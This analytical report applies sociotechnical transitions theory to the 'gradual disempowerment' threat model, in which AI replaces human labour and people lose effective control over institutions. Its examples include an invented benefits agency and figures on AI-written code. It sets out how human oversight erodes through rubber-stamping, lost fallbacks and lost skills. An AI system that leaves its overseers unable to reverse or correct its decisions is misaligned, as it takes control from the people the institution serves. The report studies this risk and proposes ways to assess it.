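# Using sociotechnical transitions theory to analyse the gradual loss of human control over institutions

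## Transitions theory and the gradual disempowerment argument

Sociotechnical transitions theory is a branch of innovation studies concerned with how a society moves from one established way of meeting a need to another, such as from sailing ships to steamships or from coal-fired power stations to wind and solar power. Most researchers in the field use the multi-level perspective, a framework in which transitions result from interactions between developments at three levels. These are the small protected spaces where new things grow, the established order, and the outside conditions that nobody at the other two levels can change in the short run.

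Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces them step by step, without a sudden takeover. Much of the replacement would happen inside human-run institutions, which are organised activities, such as a benefits agency or a stock exchange, where people make the decisions and the work depends on them. Such an institution looks much like an established order in the transitions sense, and AI looks like the innovation that might displace it. If the likeness holds, transitions research on ships and power grids might help an analyst see how AI could replace the people in such an institution, and when anyone could still prevent it.

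### The three levels

Wesche and Hendriks (2026), in *The Multi-level Perspective on Sustainability Transitions*, trace the framework to the "Twente school", a group of scholars who combined two lines of thought. They took from evolutionary economics the idea that firms produce variations and a market selects among them, and from the sociology of innovation the idea that social groups also argue about what a new technology is and what it is for. In the 1990s, Arie Rip and René Kemp used this combination to describe how a radical innovation develops. It begins in a small niche, existing industries select and adopt it, and it eventually becomes part of the slow-moving background to everyone's life.

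Frank Geels's *Technological transitions as evolutionary reconfiguration processes* (2002) then shifted the focus from the innovation's journey to the system the innovation enters, using the passage from sail to steam between 1780 and 1900 as its case. This shift matters for studying AI in institutions because counting the offices that have bought a tool tracks the tool's spread but reveals little about how the offices have changed.

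A sociotechnical system is the set of technologies, organisations, users, infrastructure and markets that together perform a function for society. Geels (2004), in *From sectoral systems of innovation to socio-technical systems*, defines the system by that function (transport, housing, communication) and insists on including users, whom earlier work on innovation had tended to leave out. The rules, habits and shared beliefs of the people who run, supply, regulate and use the system keep it as it is, and Geels calls these the regime. Geels and Schot (2007), in *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways*, sort the rules into regulative rules, such as laws and standards; normative rules, such as roles and expectations of proper behaviour; and cognitive rules, such as beliefs about what the problem is and where to look for solutions.

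A benefits agency, an example added here, has all three kinds of rule. The statute on entitlement is a regulative rule, a caseworker's sense of what she owes a claimant is a normative one, and a shared belief that fraud is the main danger is a cognitive one. The agency could replace all its software without changing any of these rules. The rules could also change while its staff, building and letterhead stayed the same, which would be harder to notice.

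A niche is a protected space in which a radical innovation develops before it can compete in the mainstream. Innovations need the protection because they usually perform badly at first. Public authorities may provide it through subsidies, and companies may provide it through research projects that nobody expects to make money soon. Geels and Schot treat niches and regimes as communities of different sizes whose members share rules. A niche's community is small, people come and go, and the rules are still being made, so its members have to work hard to keep it going.

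The landscape includes whatever actors in the system cannot change in the short run. Geels and Schot include conditions that barely change (climate), long trends (the industrialisation of Germany in the late nineteenth century) and sudden shocks (a war, a jump in the oil price). A landscape change puts pressure on a regime only after somebody notices it, interprets it and acts on it.

In the standard account of a transition, a niche innovation gathers momentum as it improves, gets cheaper and attracts powerful supporters. Meanwhile, changes in the landscape put pressure on the regime. When that pressure begins to destabilise the regime, an innovation that is ready can spread beyond its niche.

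### Lock-in

Windows of this kind are rare because of lock-in, researchers' term for the economic, social and political mechanisms that make established systems hard to change.

The economic mechanisms are the most familiar. Owners have sunk money into plant and infrastructure that a new technology would make worthless. Large-scale production has lowered the old technology's costs, and people have learned over decades how to get the best from it, so a new technology has to compete with it while still crude.

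Social lock-in works through routines and relationships. Engineers and managers keep looking in the same places, suppliers and customers trust the people they already know, and users arrange their lives around what exists. Geels cites a study of metal-plating firms that never raised environmental questions in meetings with their customers. No law or cost prevented them from asking, but they felt it would be inappropriate and assumed that customers cared more about consistent quality.

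Political lock-in comes from regulations that favour incumbents (the organisations and groups that run the established system) and from incumbents' lobbying to defend those regulations. Contracts can have a similar effect. Geels gives the example of a British nuclear reprocessing plant that kept operating partly because its operator had binding agreements with foreign customers. He adds that rules depend on each other, so it is difficult to change one without changing several others.

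Firms in a locked-in system still compete, invest and bring out better products, sometimes with large gains over time, but they do so in predictable directions. Such a system can persist long after a better one is available, because changing it would be expensive or would offend people.

### Four phases and four pathways

Wesche and Hendriks divide a transition into four phases. During experimentation, entrepreneurs, activists and other relative outsiders develop an innovation at the edge of the existing system. During stabilisation, the innovation gains a foothold in some market, which brings in steadier money, and its makers settle on a dominant design. During diffusion, the innovation competes directly in mainstream markets, and people fight over it in business, in policy and in how they describe the problem. By the last phase, institutionalisation, the new system has replaced the old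 one, and regulators, professional standards, habits and views of what is normal have formed around it.

Their worked example is German electricity. Research programmes after the oil crises of the 1970s supported wind and solar power, but the equipment was poor and expensive, and few people installed it. In 1990, while the government was preoccupied with reunification, parliament passed a law requiring utilities to buy renewable electricity at 90% of the retail price. In 1994 the environment minister, Angela Merkel, thought it unlikely that renewables would ever supply more than 4% of the country's electricity. Renewables supplied 6.6% in 2000, 15.9% in 2009 and 44.6% in 2022.

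For much of that time, the big utilities merged, expanded abroad and invested in new coal and gas plants. In 2010 they still produced only 6.5% of Germany's renewable electricity. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the government returned to its plan to phase out nuclear power. The utilities' incomes fell, and in 2014 E.ON, one of the largest, split in two.

Wesche and Hendriks find that the case fits the framework very well, though they allow for quibbles about where a phase begins. They chose the case as an illustration, so its fit is weak evidence for the theory. It does show that well-placed people can badly misjudge an early phase, since in 1994 the minister and the utilities would have said that no transition was under way.

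Not every transition runs from the bottom up like this. Critics complained that early versions of the theory put too much weight on niches, and Geels and Schot answered with a typology of four transition pathways, typical routes from one regime to another. Part of it rests on the difference between an innovation that competes to replace the existing system and a symbiotic innovation, which incumbents can adopt as an addition to it. The pathways, whose conditions depend on the timing of pressure as well as on the kind of innovation, are these:

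- In transformation, incumbents respond to pressure from the landscape by gradually adjusting the system and its rules, and they survive the change.
- In substitution, an innovation that has matured in a niche breaks through and replaces the existing system, or large parts of it.
- In reconfiguration, incumbents take symbiotic innovations into the system, and the knock-on effects gradually alter how the whole fits together.
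- In de-alignment and re-alignment, strong pressure breaks up the old system before a replacement is ready, several innovations compete in the gap, and a new system forms around one of them.

Wesche and Hendriks report that researchers increasingly regard substitution as the exception, and that change in a whole system more often looks like reconfiguration. Substitution is probably still what most people picture when they hear that AI will replace an institution.

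### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Most accounts of catastrophe from AI involve a system, or a group of systems, that seizes control. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to a comparable loss in which nothing of the kind happens. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Large societal systems such as economies and states broadly serve people at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
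2. People keep these systems in line partly through explicit control. They vote, and they choose what to buy.
3. The systems also need human labour and thought in order to run, and this need ties them to what people want even where nobody is voting on anything.
4. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both of these ties weaken.
5. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI can pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
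6. Organisations and states that keep people in their places lose ground to those that do not, so holding out does not work for long.
7. Losses in the economy, culture and the state feed each other, and at some point people can no longer win their influence back.

The dependence on human participation is the least familiar part of the argument, and the rest relies heavily on it. A government that needs its citizens' taxes, soldiers and clerks has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. A clerk who thinks an order is monstrous can delay it, resign, or talk to a journalist, and the people who give orders know this, so they mostly avoid giving such orders. No constitution lists this as a check on power, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

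Explicit control also depends on participation. A shopper's choices count in proportion to the money she has to spend, and for most people that money comes from work. If AI does the work, she keeps the right to choose, but producers have less reason to care what she chooses. Votes could lose influence in a similar way. An election decides who gives instructions to the state, but even if it is fair, voters and ministers who no longer understand what the state's institutions are doing will struggle to steer them.

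In the gradual disempowerment argument, humans can lose control of their institutions without anyone wanting that to happen. A manager replaces a team with AI because a competitor has done so, and a ministry automates its casework because its backlog is a scandal and its budget is short. Each decision makes sense to the person making it. The argument also doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities or on an AI that plots against its owners. Kulveit and colleagues consider the result a catastrophe because it is permanent.

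In October 2026, CBS News introduced the gradual disempowerment argument to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, in which one researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem".

The claim about dependence is plausible but hard to test because, as its proponents say, there is no large society without such dependence to compare with. The claim about competition has drawn more direct criticism. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues allow only for feedback that makes things worse. On his reading, they depict a society that slides towards disaster while its members look on. Against this, he points to the Luddites who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, the rioters who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who went on strike and bargained over the use of AI in 2023. He also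 expects Europe, China and the United States to go different ways because their institutions differ, so he doubts that any loss of influence would be global.

These examples show that people resist, but not that they succeed, and Jedlička grants that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. His point about diverging regions is stronger, but it does not fully answer the claim about competition either, because regions also compete. A country that keeps people in charge of its economy must still trade with countries that have not, and may have to defend itself against them. Kulveit and colleagues mostly set revolt aside because they assume that a state with AI-enhanced security forces could contain it. That may be right late in the process, but it does not cover the earlier years, when officials, workers and voters still have the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues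 argue they will lose.

### Where the two meet

Transitions theory and the gradual disempowerment argument both describe an established order and something new that may gradually displace it. AI tools often start in conditions that resemble a niche, such as a pilot project that a ministry funds without expecting savings, or a trial on old cases where mistakes hurt nobody. Lock-in would explain why an agency might keep working in its old way for years after capable tools became available. Its staff know the old procedures, the law requires a named officer to sign, and unions and existing suppliers defend their positions.

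Lock-in would also help to explain why the change might be hard to undo. When an agency lets its caseworkers go, it loses their knowledge of how to decide difficult claims. Other bodies adapt their own systems to the output of the agency's new system, and the firm that supplies it gains an interest in keeping the rules as they are. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence effectively irreversible, and the ordinary lock-in that keeps a power grid or a railway gauge in place could explain much of that irreversibility.

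Much of what Kulveit and colleagues value as dependence on human participation is what transitions researchers call lock-in. An agency that depends on its caseworkers cannot easily change, and that dependence gives them some say in what it does. Sustainability researchers usually treat lock-in as an obstacle because it keeps, for example, coal plants open. In a human-run institution, part of it is a safeguard, so a reformer who removes it to make the institution more efficient may also remove people's influence over it.

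Transitions theory also helps locate the disagreement between Jedlička and Kulveit and colleagues. Geels and Schot distinguish two processes by which the rules of a regime change. In the indirect process, firms try different things, the market rewards some of them, and the successful routines spread. In the direct process, social groups act on the rules themselves by negotiating, campaigning and legislating. The claim that those who resist replacement get outcompeted belongs to the indirect process, and Jedlička in effect objects that the argument omits the direct one. Geels and Schot hold that both run at once, which suggests asking how much of a given institution's change comes from each. A stock exchange that competes for traders is more exposed to market selection than a benefits agency, which has no rival and whose rules a parliament can rewrite.

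### Where they part

The multi-level perspective began as a way to explain past changes in technology, and most of its users now study changes they would like to see happen faster. Wesche and Hendriks list among the field's current topics how innovations accelerate and how governments can deliberately phase out an old system. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, warn of a change they want to prevent. An analyst of disempowerment can still use the field's findings, but has to apply them to the opposite goal. Research on what moves an innovation from a small market into the mainstream provides warning signs, and research on how regimes collapse helps identify what needs protecting.

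Transitions theory and the disempowerment argument differ more deeply over the role of people. Geels writes that sociotechnical systems "do not function autonomously" and result from what human actors do. He meant this as a correction to accounts of technology that leave out people, and it is plainly true of shipping and electricity. Steam changed who worked on ships and what they did, but people ran the shipping system before and after. Kulveit and colleagues fear an end state in which systems hardly need human activity. The historical cases behind the theory include no such transition, so an analyst can learn from them how an existing order gives way, but much less about what follows when the new order has few people in it.

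This also bears on whether disempowerment would be permanent. In transitions theory, lock-in is strong but breakable, because outsiders can always start again in some niche, and campaigners, rival firms and voters can press on the regime from outside. All of these groups have some means of their own. If gradual disempowerment took those means away, the usual way out of lock-in would no longer be available. This is an inference from the two theories together and does not appear in the sources for either.

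### AI at each of the three levels

Three works from 2026 come close to joining the two literatures. Jedlička's is the closest because he applies lock-in and path dependence directly to gradual disempowerment, but he takes these concepts from institutional economics and sociology rather than from the multi-level perspective. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, starts from Geels. He treats AI itself as an emerging regime, in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes capability possible, and capability may or may not yield productivity. He warns that dependence on AI could become fixed before governments respond. He uses "structural misalignment" to mean that the parts of this regime develop out of step with one another, whereas Kulveit and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between what a system does and what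 people want. *What Capital After Labor?* (2026) applies the three levels to Korean firms, where evaluation by hours worked is the regime, evaluation by output is the niche, and the growing use of AI is pressure from the landscape.

No published study appears to place an institution on one of the four pathways and use that placement to work out what happens to human control. Any such conclusion would be an inference from a theory that, according to *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), relies mostly on metaphor and qualitative case studies.

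Existing attempts to apply the theory place AI at different levels. Herrera puts it in the regime, the study of Korean firms puts it in the landscape, and an argument about replacement naturally starts with AI in a niche. All three placements can be correct for a single institution. In a benefits agency, a trial of automated decisions in one regional office is a niche. The general advance of AI, which no one at the agency can influence, is landscape. The commercial platform on which caseworkers already draft every letter is part of the established system, and their habit of relying on it is part of the regime. An analyst who writes only that "AI" is putting pressure on the agency conflates these three things, and measures that would work on one will often have no effect on the others.

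## Choosing an institution and defining human control over it

An analyst has to decide what belongs to "the benefits system" before asking how AI is affecting it. The same change can look like a transition or routine maintenance, depending on where she draws the boundary.

### Drawing the boundary

In *Socio-technological regimes and transition contexts*, Berkhout, Smith and Stirling (2004) objected that in the multi-level perspective "it is unclear how these conceptual levels should be applied empirically". Geels and Schot, who quote the objection, illustrate it with electricity. An analyst could define the regime as everything built around one fuel, or as the whole system of producing, distributing and consuming power. If gas displaces coal, one regime has replaced another under the first definition, but under the second, power stations have changed one of their inputs while the grid and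 its customers carry on as before.

Geels and Schot accept that objects of study are nested. Transport, for example, includes land transport, which includes trains, buses, cars and bicycles, each with local and long-distance forms. But they distinguish this nesting from the levels of niche, regime and landscape. The analyst should first choose the object of study, then look for those three levels in it.

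They also require the object to be at least as large as an organisational field, which the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell define as all the organisations that make up a recognised area of institutional life, including suppliers, consumers, regulators and others that offer similar services. A new technology that affects only one industry is too small to qualify, because a transition also changes policies, cultural meanings and what users do.

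This reply makes any single analysis clear but gives no basis for choosing which object to analyse, so two analysts can still reach opposite conclusions about the same events without either making a mistake.

Where the analyst draws the institution's boundary matters more with AI than it did with coal. Replacing coal with gas in a grid can fairly count as a change of inputs. At the level of the whole welfare state, replacing caseworkers with software is also a change of inputs, since the payments still go out, but caseworkers, unlike coal, help decide how people are treated. If people's participation keeps institutions responsive, losing it matters a great deal, and an analyst who only draws the boundary wide could miss that loss. It seems safer to use the field to work out the pathway, and to ask about control inside the organisation that makes the decisions as well.

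### The benefits agency

The running example is an invented national agency that decides claims for disability benefit. Parliament writes the statute, a minister issues guidance, and caseworkers decide the claims. Supervisors can overturn a caseworker, and a tribunal can overturn the agency. Taxes pay for all of it. Caseworkers write their letters on a commercial platform, which now also uses a language model to draft the decisions. A caseworker approves or changes each draft. Each caseworker reviews 120 drafts in an eight-hour day, or one every four minutes.

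The agency alone is too small to meet Geels and Schot's minimum for an object of study. The field around it includes the ministry, the platform's vendor, the doctors who write medical reports, the tribunal, the charities that advise claimants, and the claimants. A transition is probably under way if doctors start writing their reports for the model to process, charities use their own models to draft appeals, and the tribunal accepts a model's summary as evidence. If the agency changes its software and everyone else carries on as before, there has been no transition.

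Transitions researchers have less experience with public agencies than with power companies. In *Sustainability transitions and the state*, Johnstone and Newell (2017) noted growing interest in politics and power but found that few researchers had made the state itself the focus of analysis. In the German electricity case, parliament changed the rules for an industry run by others, whereas the state is itself the incumbent in a benefits agency.

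### What it means for incumbents to survive

When transitions researchers report that incumbents survived, they mostly mean that the organisations did. That is enough for shipping or electricity, where people stayed in charge throughout, but for a human-run institution "the incumbents survive" can mean three things:

- The organisation continues, with its name, budget and legal powers.
- The people inside it still decide what it does.
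- The public it serves can still influence it, for instance through appeals and elections.

Any of these can hold without the others. An agency could keep its name and its minister while a model decides every claim. Another could employ only people and still ignore its claimants. If a government abolished an agency and gave its work to town councils, people would still decide the claims, and voters might have more influence than before.

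Gradual disempowerment concerns the people inside an institution and the public, so the survival of incumbent organisations does not show that humans have kept control. Some transitions research does look beyond the organisation. *The governance of sustainable socio-technical transitions* (Smith, Stirling and Berkhout, 2005) analyses power directly and ties the power to bring about change to membership of the regime. But membership is a poor guide to influence once software makes most of the decisions, because a caseworker who only approves drafts is still a member of the regime.

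### Formal authority and effective control

People could have the right to decide without actual control long before AI. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority, and they model how one party can have formal authority while another has real authority.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because she might do worse by choosing blindly. His proposal therefore determines which project is chosen with probability (1 − E)e, although she always has the right to overrule him.

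Aghion and Tirole wrote about human subordinates, but their model extends easily to software that drafts decisions. Suppose that four minutes are enough for a caseworker to establish the facts in one claim out of ten, and that a draft is always ready. Then E is 0.1, e is 1, and the outcome of 90% of claims depends on the draft.

The same model helps to explain why nobody fixes this. Let B be the value to the superior of her favourite project, and α the share of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Her expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of informing herself, is EB + (1 − E)eαB, so each extra unit of E is worth (1 − eα)B to her. If the drafts give the agency 95% of what it wants, this is only 0.05B. The better the drafts are on average, the less reason the agency has to pay for checking them, and claimants bear the consequences when a draft is wrong.

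In this model, rubber-stamping is a rational response to a lack of information. Giving caseworkers more time per claim would therefore do more to reduce it than telling them to be vigilant, which would achieve little. Aghion and Tirole also find that urgency shifts real authority to subordinates, and an agency with a backlog is always under time pressure.

A human subordinate keeps the real authority he gains, but when software does the drafting, it is less clear who gains that authority. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) draws on Max Weber's distinction between the formal right to command and the probability that people obey. It argues that an AI agent has no ambition of its own and is therefore a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on. In the benefits agency, those people would be the vendor's engineers and the few officials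 who configure the platform. The argument holds only to the extent that the software does what those people intended.

Effective human control here means people's practical ability to set an institution's aims, reverse its decisions and change how it works, regardless of their formal authority. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe human agency in similar terms and warn that formal authority could persist after effective influence has disappeared. They add that human agency does not require people to supervise every action, which would be impractical in an institution that handles thousands of claims a day.

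### Four questions about control

An analyst can check an institution against the definition by asking four questions. Each question draws on published work, but the combination is new to this report, and nobody has yet tested it on a real institution.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that whoever is in control must also be able to reset those goals later. Suppose parliament decides that claimants with missing paperwork should get the benefit of the doubt. The analyst would ask whether the agency's decisions then change, how long that takes, and whose cooperation the agency needs.

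*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) points out that an organisation that rents a model can change its prompts and workflows but not the values the vendor trained into it. Park gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta 20 management scenarios with two options each, then changed the context to give the models a legitimate reason to switch. Meta's model was much less able to switch after alignment training, the stage at which a vendor tunes a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid, or more so.

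Park also calculates how much harder switching becomes as a default gets stronger, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence from even odds is 0.51 for a model that favours an option 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99%, and 2.76 at 99.9%. The experiments tested business decisions on models that have since been replaced, so the degree of rigidity may differ for disability claims. The agency would still depend on the vendor unless it trained and ran its own model, a case that Park leaves out.

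Aghion and Tirole ask who can reverse a decision. The answer depends on information and time as well as rank. Chin and colleagues describe how Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion in May 2026, on the anniversary of the Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that reportedly came from a generative AI tool. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval, and some reportedly signed without opening the attachments. Someone reportedly added the slogan later without sending it up for approval, so even careful readers might have missed it.

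One measure of human control in the benefits agency is how often caseworkers change a draft. A low rate could mean either that the drafts are accurate or that the caseworkers are inattentive. The tribunal offers a partial check, since its members spend far longer on each case. If they overturn many decisions that caseworkers approved without changes, those approvals are probably weak evidence of human control. Because claimants who appeal are not a random sample, the overturned decisions are better evidence that a problem exists than of how large it is.

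*Could the work continue without AI?* Reversing one decision is easier than ending the use of AI altogether. Chin and colleagues recommend that organisations keep a fallback plan in case they have to withdraw an AI system, and give the example of Klarna, a payments company. Klarna reported that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents, and the company sharply slowed hiring. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna committed to rehiring. It could do so because many people know how to do customer service. Hardly anyone outside a benefits agency learns to decide disability claims, so an agency that lets its caseworkers go may find nobody qualified to hire if it later has to withdraw the AI.

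Those who stay may also lose some of their skill. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials in which people worked on problems with an AI assistant that the researchers then removed without warning. Afterwards, in a task on fractions, these people solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. This is a short-term effect on simple tasks, and years of casework might have a different effect. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes the loss of skill as one step in a longer process. Institutions come to see human deliberation as too slow and delegate more of it, people lose the capacity for it, and eventually nobody can contest what the system decides. The trials lend some support to the step from delegation to lost capacity, but not to the others.

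*Does the institution still depend on people's work, taxes or consent?* This question is more about how long people are likely to keep control than whether they have it today. It draws on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which uses the rentier state as its main illustration. Such a state is funded by oil or similar revenue and can be less responsive to its citizens because it does not need their taxes.

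The comparison suits a state better than a benefits agency, since claimants have never funded the agency. But the agency does depend on claimants to report changes in their circumstances and on doctors to fill in its forms honestly, as well as on its own staff. Kulveit and colleagues note that even basic state functions, such as tax collection, depend on widespread voluntary compliance. If the agency could get all the information it needs from bank and hospital records, it would have less reason to care whether claimants think it is fair.

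### Control compared with what?

In reply to the objection that people cannot lose control they never had, Chin and colleagues argue that absolute control does not exist and nobody needs it. A shepherd with a dog, for example, controls the flock without commanding each sheep. Someone might raise the objection about a benefits office where caseworkers followed scripts, supervisors signed whatever reached their desks, and claimants waited months for a hearing. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that present institutions satisfy people's wishes to some degree.

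Both replies seem right, but an analyst who accepts them could still compare today's agency with an ideal one and blame AI for the whole difference. The analyst therefore needs a baseline. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) includes one in its measure for a single person who takes advice from an AI system. The measure starts with the value she could have attained with no adviser and subtracts the value she can expect with one. Both values are judged by the goals she had at the start, so a change in what she wants cannot hide a loss. A negative result would mean that the adviser had helped her.

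An agency has no single set of goals, and parliament is entitled to change the ones it has, so only the design of this measure carries over. The analyst can pick a date before the model arrived, answer the four questions for that date, and answer them again for the present. Where budgets or laws changed in the same years, an office that never adopted the model makes a useful comparison, because caseworkers also leave when a government cuts their pay. For the invented agency, the answers might look like this:

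| Question | Before the model drafted decisions | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aims? | Parliament and the minister; caseworkers use their judgement in doubtful cases | Parliament and the minister; the vendor's training affects the drafts in doubtful cases |
| Who can reverse a decision? | Supervisors, who reread one decision in twenty, and the tribunal | Caseworkers, with four minutes per draft, supervisors, and the tribunal |
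| Could the work continue without AI? | Yes | For a few weeks, because half the experienced caseworkers have left |
| Does it depend on people? | On 2,000 caseworkers, on taxes and on honest reporting | On 600 caseworkers, on taxes and less on honest reporting |

The missing fallback matters most, so adding these answers up into a score would be a mistake. Without a fallback, the agency cannot easily undo the other changes. A ministry that dislikes the vendor's influence on doubtful cases, for example, can threaten to cancel the contract only if somebody else can do the work.

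The answers also depend on whose control the analyst means. Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. The minister may well have gained some control, because new guidance now reaches every draft overnight, whereas caseworkers used to grumble and delay. Kulveit and colleagues list this kind of obedience among the reasons governments will want AI. Meanwhile, a claimant with an unusual illness may have lost the one official who would have made an exception for her. An analyst who interviewed only the ministry would report that human control had increased, so she should put the four questions separately to ministers, staff and claimants.

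## Working out which pathway an institution is on

The four questions about control show what has changed in an institution. To explain how the change came about and where it may lead, the analyst has to place the institution on one of the four pathways. Geels and Schot distinguish the pathways by the timing of pressure and the kind of innovation, so she has to judge how ready the innovation is when pressure arrives, how strong that pressure is, and whether incumbents can absorb the innovation.

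### Readiness

Geels and Schot propose four indicators that an innovation is ready to leave its niche:

- Its developers have settled on a dominant design.
- Powerful actors have joined the network that supports it.
- Its price and performance have improved, and people strongly expect further improvement.
- Its uses in various market niches add up to more than 5% of the market.

The indicators for design, backing and price come from studies of how niches develop. The 5% mark comes from Everett Rogers's work on the diffusion of innovations, in which he estimates that adoption may start to sustain itself somewhere between 5% and 20%. Because 5% is the bottom of that range, an innovation with a 6% share could still stall.

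Geels and Schot call the indicators reasonable proxies and admit that readiness is partly a matter of opinion, since the people promoting an innovation may see it differently from the incumbents. They don't explain what to do when the indicators conflict, so it seems best to report each one separately.

### Pressure from the landscape

Geels and Schot take their types of pressure from Suarez and Oliva's *Environmental change and organizational transformation* (2005), which studied how firms responded to major economic reforms in emerging economies. Its typology describes a change in a firm's surroundings by its frequency (how often disturbances come), amplitude (how far they push conditions from where they started), speed, and scope (how many aspects of the surroundings they affect at once).

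| Type of change | Frequency | Amplitude | Speed | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular change | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Hyperturbulence | High | Low | High | Low |
| Specific shock | Low | High | High | Low |
| Disruptive change | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Avalanche | Low | High | High | High |

For a benefits agency, regular change might be a population that grows by a fraction of a percent each year. A pandemic that triples claims within a month would be a specific shock, whose effects can fade completely or leave a permanent change. Disruptive change might be an ageing population that pushes claims up for twenty years. An avalanche might be a debt crisis that, within a single winter, cuts the budget, multiplies claims and brings down the government.

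Geels and Schot leave out hyperturbulence because they expect such rapid, repeated changes in markets, not in the landscape. That assumption is less reliable for AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares nine of the company's models from a period of about two years, and an agency that buys AI has no influence over that pace. Each release may change little for the agency, but the releases all push in the same direction, so an analyst should probably judge the whole series, which looks more like disruptive or avalanche change.

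Disruptive change is easy to underrate because it starts slowly and looks moderate in its early years. Whether a change counts as slow also depends on the institution. The historical transitions took decades, whereas AI has changed some kinds of work within two years. Two years is fast for an agency that needs an act of parliament to change its procedures, though perhaps not for a start-up.

Landscape developments can also strengthen a regime. A scandal over automated decisions abroad, for example, could make ministers keener to keep their caseworkers.

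### Symbiotic or competing

Geels and Schot describe a symbiotic innovation as a "competence-enhancing add-on", so whether AI is symbiotic depends on whose competence the analyst is considering. A model that drafts decisions is symbiotic for the agency because it makes the agency more productive, but it may compete with a caseworker whose skill lies in deciding claims. The analyst should therefore answer separately for the organisation and for the people who work in it. The answer for the organisation belongs in the decision table, because the pathways describe what happens to incumbents. The answer for the people is an early sign of what may happen to human control.

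### The decision table

The table below condenses the propositions in which Geels and Schot set out the conditions for each pathway.

| Pressure from the landscape | Is the innovation ready? | Relation to the regime | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond regular change | Yes or no | Either | The regime reproduces itself |
| Moderate, as in the early years of disruptive change | No | Any additions are symbiotic and leave the basic structure intact | Transformation |
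| Strong: a specific shock, an avalanche, or disruptive change that has built up | Yes | Competing | Substitution |
| No particular type, but pressure helps the additions accumulate | Ready enough for incumbents to adopt | Symbiotic, and leads to changes in the basic structure | Reconfiguration |
| Avalanche | No | Several innovations compete | De-alignment and re-alignment |

According to the first row, a radical innovation, however good, has little chance against a regime that is under no pressure. For AI, this means a capable system alone would not displace a stable institution. Something else, such as a budget crisis or a loss of public confidence, would have to weaken the institution first.

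The propositions do not cover a specific shock that arrives before any innovation is ready, such as a flood of claims that no existing AI system could handle. Since such shocks can fade, the agency might return to its old ways. Transformation and reconfiguration are also hard to tell apart early on, because both can begin with incumbents adding something useful. An analyst can distinguish them only once it is clear whether the additions have changed the basic structure.

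Geels and Schot describe the pathways as ideal types and warn that applying them requires care and weighing arguments. Some of their own historical examples mix two pathways, so an analyst should expect an institution to match any one pathway approximately at best.

### Software development

Backing is the easiest of the four indicators to check for AI in software development. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, which sells one of the main coding tools, was worth almost $1 trillion as it prepared to go public. Large incumbents also back AI coding. According to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Meta expected 65% of the engineers in some teams to write more than three quarters of their code with AI in the first half of 2026.

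Performance has improved quickly. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 models could reliably complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later they could complete tasks that take 12 hours. Prices are harder to compare with wages, but the same article describes agents that spent a total of 800 hours on a research problem and got further than two human researchers did in about a week. The computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

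It is less clear whether there is a dominant design. Developers used chatbots until about 2025, then agents that edited files, and now use agents that work for hours and delegate to other agents. JetBrains (2026), which makes programming tools, describes a shared protocol for adding agents to its products and a way to combine several in one workflow, which suggests that the connections between tools are becoming standard. But *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found that agents' configuration conventions change so often that researchers have to keep adjusting their detection methods.

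AI's share of the code depends on who counts and what they count:

- At Google, the share of new code that AI generates went from 25% in 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, as reported in Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).
- At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with low single digits before February 2025.
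- Among developers worldwide, the share was 47%, according to Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*. The figure comes from a survey that JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) describes, in which over 15,000 professional developers answered between May and July.
- In leading open-source AI projects, 17% of pull requests (batches of changes that a developer submits for review) showed traces of AI by mid-2026. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, treat this as a floor, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace.

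All of these figures are well above 5%, and AI probably passed that mark early. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites an estimate that AI was writing 29–30% of American contributors' Python functions by the end of 2024.

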